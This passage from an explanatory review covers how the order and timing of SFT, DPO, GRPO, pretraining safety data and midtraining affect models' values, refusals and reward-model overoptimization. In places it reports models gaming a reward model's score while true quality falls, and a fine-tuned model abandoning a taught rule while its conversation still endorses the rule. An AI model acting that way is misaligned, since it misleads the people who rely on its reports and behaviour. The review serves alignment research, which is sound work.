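| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

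On covered questions, the path ending in DPO amplified the lopsidedness of its data more than the reverse order did in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups, all but Qwen on education. On new questions, the gap between the two orders shrank from 8.5 points to 1.4, and nearly every path was less lopsided than its data.

Almost all of this 8.5-point gap could come from the confound mentioned earlier, the change in which method taught the imbalance. In the two-stage paths, replacing GRPO with DPO as the last stage raised amplification by nearly 8 points. Comparing paths with the same last stage is more informative. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO lowered average amplification from 8.9 to 4.4, and adding a balanced GRPO stage before DPO lowered it from 16.5 to 12.9. The earlier stage therefore had some influence on what the last one taught, but these comparisons add a stage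 rather than reorder the stages. A cleaner swap would give the imbalanced data to the same method in both orders.

Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident in its answers that a later GRPO stage has little to learn from. They measured confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (one option certain). After balanced training, it was below 0.25 for SFT alone and about 0.7 for SFT then DPO. For a question with two options, 0.7 means roughly a 95:5 split. At the temperature used for sampling, which further favours the likelier option, all eight sampled answers would agree about 89% of the time, compared with about 31% at a confidence of 0.25.

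The measurements fit this explanation, but the study did not test whether restoring the variety of answers brings amplification back. The results for Qwen count against the explanation. Adding a balanced DPO stage before GRPO cut average amplification from 12.2 to 3.8 points on Llama and OLMo, but raised it from 2.1 to 5.6 on Qwen, with an increase for every pair of groups.

The result may not hold for models that reason before they answer. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested the models with written-out reasoning, the agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the data, and both paths ending in DPO had negative amplification.

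The models may also not have learned values in the ordinary sense. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to favour high or low option numbers. On 67% of the religion questions used in training, the evangelical answer had the higher number, so a habit of picking high numbers would look like an evangelical leaning. Ordinary instruction-tuned models were also sensitive to the order of the options.

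### Removing a preference from an earlier stage

In the experiment on removing a political leaning, mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues trained Llama with SFT on each of the eleven party mixtures, which gave models with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They then varied the mixture in a later stage. For the two most extreme starting models, the next table gives the smallest tested share of opposing answers that ended the original leaning. A score below 0.4 counts as Republican and a score above 0.6 as Democratic.

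| Later stage | Starting from all-Republican SFT | Starting from all-Democratic SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Second SFT | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | 70% |
| GRPO | Not even 100% | 80% |

A roughly balanced mixture was enough for SFT, but DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers, and a larger one when the original preference was stronger. GRPO never moved the all-Republican model out of the Republican range, as we would expect if the model never sampled a Democratic answer that GRPO could reward. A penalty for drifting can't be the reason, because the researchers set it to zero for GRPO.

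The comparison overstates how much SFT differs from DPO and GRPO, though. Its learning rate was 40 times theirs, so a second SFT stage might erase more simply because it takes much larger steps.

Preferences were even harder to remove on the three-stage paths. For some starting models, no mixture in the last stage could bring agreement back to 0.5.

| Model | Never balanced with SFT, DPO, GRPO | Never balanced with SFT, GRPO, DPO |
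|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

With only one stage after SFT, at most two of the eleven starting models failed in this way. On the three-stage paths, the first two stages both used the original mixture, so the model had been trained on the preference twice before any training to remove it. This extra training could explain much of the difference. Order made a large difference for OLMo and little for Llama, and for Qwen the other order left more models stuck.

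The sequence ending in GRPO amplified new imbalances least on average, and on Llama it also kept the most of the old preference. A weak last stage would explain both results, because a stage that barely changes the model can't amplify the imbalances in its own data or undo earlier training. Low amplification therefore doesn't show that a sequence corrects earlier mistakes well.

### Do early values usually last?

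*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also finds that SFT has a lasting influence, using ordinary training data. It tracked the stances of Llama and Qwen models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed these stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers.

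The researchers then trained these models on comparisons, using DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method with a reward model. One dataset, HH-RLHF, contains human comparisons, and another, UltraFeedback, contains AI feedback. With either dataset, stances on abortion stayed close to what they were after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal overall, although PPO on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 0.20. This is one of the few experiments with human and AI feedback side by side, but the researchers applied each after SFT in a separate run, so the results can't show what happens when one follows the other.

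The comparisons may have contained little information about values. In most pairs, the better and worse answers took similar stances and differed in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.53 when the supportive answers were marked as better, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when the opposing answers were. PPO hardly moved it in either direction, though weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model allowed larger changes. So a value can survive a later stage because the data in that stage doesn't contradict it, or because the training method changes the model little even when the data does.

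Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 update, describes a similar pattern in much larger models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and released versions scored similarly on moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. Google DeepMind warns against extending this result to other model families. The team also removed reinforcement learning rather than reordering it, so we can't tell whether the same reinforcement learning would have mattered more at a different point in training.

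Earlier research suggested that fine-tuned behaviour is fragile. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. In their theory, a little further training disturbs what a model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, the fine-tuned behaviour should degrade roughly 1,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour.

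Ji and colleagues tested for this by training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the desired examples performed better at first, but declined faster during the second stage and ended up worse. The decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. In a separate test, they saved models at several points during SFT and trained each on the outputs of another. Training a later model on an earlier model's outputs always gave a lower training loss than the reverse. But some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and a lower loss might only mean that the earlier model's answers were easier to predict.

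The elasticity account implies that the model should return to its pretrained behaviour in particular. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that reversal works in both directions. Models that had learned to give harmful answers lost the habit within a few steps of training on harmless ones, just as safe models lost theirs on unsafe data. Their theory relates the speed of reversal to how varied the model's answers are. In the simplest case it reduces to

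$$\Delta S \;\propto\; S(1-S)\Big[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\Big]$$

$S$ is the probability that the model gives a desired answer, and $\Delta S$ is how much one training step changes it. The $a_i$ are the probabilities of the individual desired answers, given that the model produces one of them. The $b_i$ are the corresponding probabilities for undesired answers, and the $p_i$ are the probabilities in the new training data. The first sum is the effect of the new data, and the other two terms push the model away from its current state.

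Suppose $S$ is 0.9, the new data favour neither kind of answer, and the undesired answers are spread evenly over ten wordings. If the desired answers are also spread evenly over ten wordings, the bracket equals −0.08. If they are all the same stock refusal, it equals −0.89, so the push back is about eleven times as strong.

Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets became unsafe faster, even when the next stage used general instruction data unrelated to safety. The forces are too complex to measure in a real language model, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The experiments also used only SFT. Still, they suggest that if one source of feedback produces more uniform answers than the other, its effects may fade faster when it comes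 first.

The choice of examples in the later stage may also matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions do the most to make the model revert.

### Same answers, different histories

Two models can give similar answers after training and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues tested 297 versions of Llama with different training histories. For each model, they took the questions on which it gave the answer of the group it leaned towards, and measured the share on which it switched to the other group's answer after an intervention. This share is the flip rate. The table shows models that were trained in two stages and ended up leaning Democratic.

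| Leaning after SFT | Prompt says others chose the opposing answer | Prompt orders the opposing answer | Halving the last stage's weight changes | Fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models with a clear leaning after SFT were hard to sway with a prompt, even if the later stage had reversed that leaning. But a reversed leaning was easy to undo by changing the weights. Among models with three stages, training on 40 opposing examples flipped 83% of answers in those that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 28% in those that were already Democratic after SFT. The same broad pattern held for Qwen and OLMo. The effect of a fifth intervention, which adjusted the model's internal activations, had no consistent link to training history across the three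 models.

The rows differ in training method as well as history. No model trained with GRPO as its second stage switched from Republican to Democratic, so the last row contains only SFT and DPO models, and just eight of them.

Huang and colleagues provide more controlled evidence that earlier training can have lasting effects that test scores don't show. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed that training until the models scored about the same as before, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, harmful answers and the tone of film reviews. If training on feedback works the same way, a human-feedback stage could return a model's test scores to normal after a bad AI-feedback stage, yet the model could still relearn the bad behaviour quickly.

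A model's leanings can also pass to other models trained on its answers, even when those answers have nothing to do with values. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a general-knowledge test, a set of maths problems or a set of sentence puzzles, none of which asked for opinions. They then trained three smaller models to imitate the answers. On average, the students differed in the same direction as their teachers for every student model, training path and set of questions. The teachers' agreement scores were 62.8 points apart on the covered opinion questions, while their students' scores were only 1.5 to 5.6 points apart. The students' gap was largest when the teachers had trained with SFT then GRPO, and smallest with SFT then DPO. So a stage of training on AI-written answers can pass on a little of the teacher's training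 history.

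## Does preference and safety data work better early or late in pretraining?

The best time to add preference and safety data depends on how long the data continues, what training follows, and how developers use the finished model. In the one experiment here that swapped two equal blocks of pretraining text, safety text protected the model's refusals only when it came last. Starting earlier helped in some other experiments, but the models that started earlier also saw more safety data. All of these experiments tested the timing of training text, and none swapped the order of human and AI feedback.

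### Feedback from the first token

Developers usually add feedback after a model has already learned to imitate its pretraining text, including insults and badly written code. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added feedback during pretraining instead. They trained models with 124 million parameters, small even for 2023, on 3.3 billion tokens. Separate models learned to avoid offensive text, to avoid revealing personal information, or to write Python code that follows the standard style guide.

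Their best method overall was conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of code $x^i$, and the researchers put a tag $c^i$ in front of it, "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The model then learns to predict the tagged text in the ordinary way, by maximizing

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $n$ is the number of sentences in the document. To get good text from the finished model, the researchers start it off with the "good" tag. The model still learns from the bad sentences, but as examples of what follows a "bad" tag. On offensive text, the average score (a classifier's probability that a sample is toxic) fell from 0.0141 with standard pretraining to 0.0011, with little loss of general ability.

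Korbak and colleagues tested whether feedback works as well in fine-tuning by taking models that had finished 50% or 90% of standard pretraining and giving them feedback for the rest. A detector found about 2.3 pieces of personal information per thousand characters of output when feedback covered only the last tenth of the tokens, 1.8 when it covered the last half, and 1.3 when it covered all of pretraining. Models trained with feedback throughout also held up better under adversarial testing. On personal information, such a model took ten rounds of testing to perform as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

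In a summary of *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers suggest a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that good behaviour is easier to learn than bad behaviour is to forget. They say they don't have strong evidence for it, and the amount of feedback could be a simpler explanation for the results. The models that started earlier got two or ten times as much feedback, and the paper concludes that alignment depends closely on the amount. No model received feedback early and then went back to ordinary text, so the study can't show whether the effects of early feedback last.

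Despite the paper's title, no person judged the training text. The toxicity classifier was trained on human judgements, so its scores count as AI feedback. The personal-information detector combined fixed patterns with a small language-processing model, and the style checker applied written rules. The same scorers also evaluated the finished models, so a model that had learned to produce bad text its scorer missed would still have scored well.

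### Safety data that starts after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues varied when they introduced safety data in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (January 2026). They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. In one version, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages.

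Three models trained on safety data, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens and continuing to the end. Before that point, they trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. A fourth model trained on this filtered text throughout.

The best starting point depended on the decoding method, the way the researchers turned the model's probabilities into an answer. With standard decoding, which draws each token from the ten most likely, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest model, both before and after instruction tuning. The model that had seen only filtered text was the least safe right after pretraining.

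The other method, SafeBeam, uses the warning tag. It keeps ten partial answers at a time, checks how probable the tag is as the next token in each, and drops the half where the tag is most probable. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the safest answers.

SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and a model that sees tags from the start of pretraining (0%) gets the most practice at this. Sam and colleagues found some support for this explanation. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations separated harmful from harmless text most cleanly when the tags had been there from the start. Standard decoding doesn't check the tag's probability, so it gains less from that practice. It's less clear why standard decoding works better when safety data is introduced later. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model learns more deeply from safety data once it has some general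 knowledge, but they didn't test this.

The advantage of starting early with SafeBeam did not hold under adversarial testing, where the models that started at 20% or 60% were much more robust than the one that started at 0%. With standard decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to adversarial robustness.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model for one pass on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's refusals. Starting at 0% remained best with SafeBeam. With standard decoding, the best start moved earlier, to about 20%, and 60% was no longer among the best. The paper's main text gives 20%, but a figure caption gives 0% or 20%, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. Starting safety data late may therefore work well at first but have an effect that fades sooner under further fine-tuning.

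A later start also means less safety data. The mixture containing it covered 600 billion tokens when it was introduced at 0% of pretraining, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data. But their results only rule out that more safety data is always better. A moderate amount could be best regardless of when it is introduced. To exclude that possibility, the researchers would have to train every model on the same number of safety tokens and change only when those tokens appear.

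### The last 500 million tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, kept the amount fixed. In this experiment, published in July 2026, they took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, after 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or branches, and trained each on a different final window of 500 million tokens:

- general web text
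- web text from a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts
- mathematical web text
- machine-written educational text

All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO on the AI comparisons in UltraFeedback. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal each branch lost during DPO:

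$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{DPO}}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, averaged over three test sets. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then cost the web branch 32.2 points and the safety branch 24.0, which left them at about 57% and 64%. These are averages over three random seeds, and the difference in loss was 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9. A model that skipped the final window altogether lost 37.8 points.

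The comparisons in UltraFeedback aren't aimed at safety, so the lost refusals were a side effect, much like the fading preferences Bhandari and colleagues observed between two DPO stages. DPO changed the weights of the two branches by almost the same amount, so learning less doesn't explain why the safety branch kept its refusals.

Protection depended on which text filled the window. Maths and the second kind of web text gave none, writing about norms gave no consistent protection, and educational text helped on some tests. The writing about norms contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch is unlikely to have merely memorized how to refuse.

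To test order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same two windows, one of safety text and one of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each branch lost during DPO.

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

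The model that saw the safety text first lost about as much refusal as models that never saw it. Both branches saw the same text in the same amounts, so this is a recency effect. About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appear in the sources of the safety text, so the other two test sets are better evidence, and they show the same effect.

The protection also held with GRPO, which Lu and colleagues used to teach the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The branches reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. After training on a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. On Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

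The effect fades as the window becomes a smaller share of training. The researchers repeated the experiment from later checkpoints of the same model, always with a window of 500 million tokens. These figures use the full test sets, including the overlapping prompts, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above.

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Refusal protected |
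|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle result has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero. The protection could also have faded because later checkpoints are more mature models. But it also faded when the window shrank at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, where a window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection and one of 5 million gave almost none. If the window's share of pretraining tokens is what matters, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need a window of about 4 billion to reach 0.1%, and 40 billion to reach 1%.

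The safety branch also refused harmless requests more often and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. The two branches' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a separate classifier. The safety text therefore seems to have done more to preserve a broad habit of refusing than an ability to recognize harm. Tests of other values and of the tendency to agree with the user showed no stable differences.

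### Why "early" and "late" mean different things

The three experiments use the same words for quite different schedules.

| Experiment | Earlier condition | Later condition | Same amount of data? | Continues to the end of pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | From the first token | Last 50% or 10% | No | In both conditions |
| Sam and colleagues | From the first token | After 20% or 60% | No | In both conditions |
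| Lu and colleagues, swapped windows | Second-to-last window | Last window | Yes | Only in the later condition |

The safety text in Lu and colleagues' swap was "early" only in the sense that other text followed it. It arrived after 98% of the tokens, whereas the "late" start in Sam and colleagues' study was at 60%.

On this reading, the results don't conflict. Lu and colleagues found that feedback or safety data protects refusals when it comes at the end of pretraining, and every model that received such data in the two older experiments kept receiving it until pretraining ended. Starting early may also help, but neither of the older experiments can test for a primacy effect, because neither included a model that got the data at the start and then only ordinary text.

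Some evidence from outside safety suggests that early exposure can last. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters on web text, then on music-related text, then on instructions. Some of the models also saw music data in the first stage. After the second stage, models with and without this early exposure performed about equally well on music, but after the third, those with it had often kept much more of what they had learned. However, a full stage of music training built on the early exposure before the instruction training began.

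### Documents that describe intended behaviour

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and SFT in which a model keeps predicting text, usually from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. In 2026, several groups used it to teach models how an AI should behave. Most trained their models on articles, stories and reports about AI models, but *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used worked reasoning about safety and ordinary tasks in a shared format. These documents could affect what the model learns from later feedback, although they aren't feedback themselves because nobody judges an answer.

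Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether adding safety data to pretraining works and whether its timing matters. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with and without machine-written documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and does the right thing. They then gave the models two-option questions, such as whether they would design a successor to follow the developers' goals or, secretly, their own. The model trained without the documents chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

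Adding the documents late worked almost as well as adding them throughout pretraining, with about a tenth as many tokens. After SFT and DPO, models chose the bad option 13.2% of the time if the documents had appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% if they had appeared only in the final 1%. The researchers trained one model per condition, so the two-point gap could be chance. Before SFT, late insertion had the larger effect.

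The late documents made up only about 0.1% of all training. At that share, Lu and colleagues found clear protection at their early checkpoint and an uncertain effect at a later one. But the two studies measured different things. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each question in this comparison, while Lu and colleagues measured how well a separately trained behavior survived.

The effect was weaker in a model closer to the ones companies release. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the good-behaviour documents, another trained on documents about AI models behaving badly, and the third got neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning,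 with no safety training.

On the two-option questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, the good-behaviour and bad-behaviour models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On agent tasks, the three models' average scores were indistinguishable. Anthropic's results look more encouraging. According to a later review of this research, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about the company's written principles for Claude improved behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the effects could survive reinforcement learning.

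That review appears in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the most thorough test of how midtraining interacts with later stages. Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading jobs to ships' crews. The clerk can follow a charter, which shares the work out fairly and never mentions price, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximize profit.

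Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the two rules lead to the same choice of crew. In later tests on cases where the rules lead to different choices, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the earlier documents determined which rule each copy learned from them.

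But this influence was easy to override. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the other rule. The charter copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter copy's answers still showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as before, so a developer who only talked to it would have missed the change.

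The documents also helped less with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% on Gemma-3-27B. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. On a different Gemma model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. Most of these results come from a single seed.

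### From pretraining text to human and AI feedback

The charter experiment is the closest match to the choice between honest and confident answers described earlier. It supports the prediction that an early rule lasts until later examples clearly contradict it, and it shows that a few such examples can be enough to displace it. But Baines and colleagues used SFT examples, and a preference for confidence learned from real feedback might be harder to change than an invented rule about ships.

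The final-window result also suggests a better way to test feedback order. An experimenter could train one model on human feedback first and another on AI feedback first, put both through the same third stage, such as reinforcement learning on arithmetic, and measure how much of the human-taught behaviour each keeps. Two models that score alike after the feedback stages could still differ after the third stage.

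The direction of the effect may not carry over to feedback order. Safety text and web text mostly cover different subjects, whereas human and AI judges can give opposite labels to the same pair of answers. The safety text also protected a behavior that a later SFT stage had taught, so its success in last place doesn't mean that the last feedback stage will have the most influence. We also can't infer much about how many human labels a developer needs from the finding that a window of 0.1% to 1% of earlier training can be enough, because a preference label directly identifies the better answer, unlike a page of text.

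Lu and colleagues ran one check with human feedback, replacing the AI comparisons in the DPO stage with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Refusal fell by 9.1 points in the web branch and 6.8 in the safety branch. With either source of feedback, the safety text prevented about a quarter of the loss. The losses were much smaller with human votes, but that run also used only a third as many comparisons, so the change of judges may not be the reason. Each run used only one source, so the check doesn't show what would happen if one followed the other.

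## Can people give all their feedback at the start?

People usually can't give all their feedback at the start if a reward model trained on it will guide a lot of further training. The reward model learns from answers that an early version of the language model gave, and its scores become unreliable as training changes the language model's answers. But in experiments that kept collecting labels throughout training, it made little difference whether most of them came early or late. These experiments varied the timing of labels, mostly from a simulated judge, and none swapped the order of human and AI feedback.

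### How a reward model goes stale

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions directly and gets 45 right. It hedges on the other 50 and gets 20 right. From people's comparisons of these answers, the reward model learns to favour direct answers, which are usually right. Reinforcement learning then makes the model answer all 100 questions directly, without getting any more of them right. Its average score from the reward model rises, but it now gives 35 direct, wrong answers instead of 5. People saw few answers of this kind, so the reward model learned little about them from the comparisons.

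This is an example of overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score. At first the fine-tuned model also satisfies people's true preferences better, but after a while it often starts to satisfy them less. To study this cheaply, researchers usually replace people with a large "gold" reward model. They train smaller reward models on its choices and treat its score as the true one.

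Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method to work out how the true score changes during reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in true score, and $d$ measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength from earlier). The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the model is worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

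A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model but didn't measurably raise the true score. Training without a separate reward model doesn't solve it either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score.

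People could instead give many more labels at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much this helps. In their simplified model, the average gain in true score, $\Delta$, can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is large and $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises this ceiling by about 3%, and going to 100,000 raises it by 11%. If $p$ is 0.01, the increases are 6% and 20%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the true score did grow in roughly this way.

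The proof assumes that the researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good, which fairly describes giving all the feedback at the start. In later rounds, the pairs come from a model that earlier labels have already improved, so the same ceiling needn't apply. The experiments also drew every answer from one fixed model. They show that returns diminish quickly when people judge only the first model's answers, but they don't measure how much better labels on later models' answers would be.

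### Early, even and late questions

The best-known test of giving all the feedback at the start is in Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which used games and simulated robots. The system being trained, called the agent, never saw the game's score. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained.

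In one variation, the researchers collected every comparison at the beginning and labeled them using the hidden score, so the labels contained no mistakes. The reward model still captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A likely reason is that the first clips came from an untrained agent. An agent that moves its paddle at random loses many points and wins few, so comparisons of its play contain much more information about losing than about winning. A language model that has been through SFT already gives both good and bad answers, so the Pong result probably overstates the problem for language models.

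Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, but in their standard method they still asked for more labels early on. The rate of labeling fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the second hour of training would produce roughly as many labels as the third and fourth hours together. They wanted a reward model that was good from the start but could still adapt later. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model before the agent began learning, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy". The experiment therefore compares feedback that stops with feedback that tapers off, and doesn't show that a late label is more useful than an early one.

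*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, compared schedules more directly. The researchers trained simulated robots on three schedules with the same total number of questions. The even schedule had the same number of questions in each round. The front-loaded schedule started with twice that number and then had fewer, while the back-loaded schedule started with half that number and then had more. A simulated judge answered every question correctly, and the researchers ran each schedule ten times.

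They rated the even schedule as the most effective but reported "no big gain" from the choice of schedule in most tasks, so its advantage was probably small. Their training method may have made timing matter less. The agent explored a wide range of movements before the first question, which made the early clips more informative than those in the Pong experiment. The method also rescored all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changed, which limited the damage from early errors.

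*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a more recent method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". R4 deliberately collects ratings often at first and then less and less often. The early ratings are meant to give the reward model a sensible starting point, and the longer gaps later give the agent time to adapt after each update, so that its new behaviour is more informative.

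R4 did as well as or better than four rival methods on six simulated tasks, but the schedule doesn't seem to be the reason. When the researchers removed both the schedule and a rule for choosing which clips to rate, R4 performed about as well in two of the three tasks they checked. Either one alone was enough to maintain its performance, and using both brought small improvements. The rival methods did the same or worse with the early-heavy schedule. This fits the *B-Pref* result, since in both studies the feedback continued and its exact distribution had little effect.

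Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight human participants, who gave all their ratings before training began. The clips they rated came from every stage of an earlier agent's training on the true reward, so they showed both clumsy and skilled behaviour. This should avoid the main weakness of the Pong experiment. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, 100 human ratings worked nearly as well as simulated ones.

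Even so, the agents trained on human ratings finished that task with an average true score of −27.7, while the earlier agent's clips averaged −13.3 (higher is better). The participants weren't judging by exactly this score, and no group gave ratings during training, so we can't tell whether fresh ratings would have closed the gap. A language-model developer could similarly widen the range of early comparisons by including answers from stronger models, but those answers may not contain the errors that later training produces.

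### Repeated rounds with language models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested collecting new feedback on a language model in each of four rounds. In each round, the current model gave two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then used it for reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, reinforcement learning restarted from the original SFT model every round, so earlier rounds could affect later ones only through the reward model.

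| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Number | True score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 1,000 | Negative beyond a KL of about 200 |
| Newest round only, in round four | 1,000 | Positive even at high KL |
| Sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest round only |
| All four rounds together | 4,000 | Best, especially at a KL of 50–200 |

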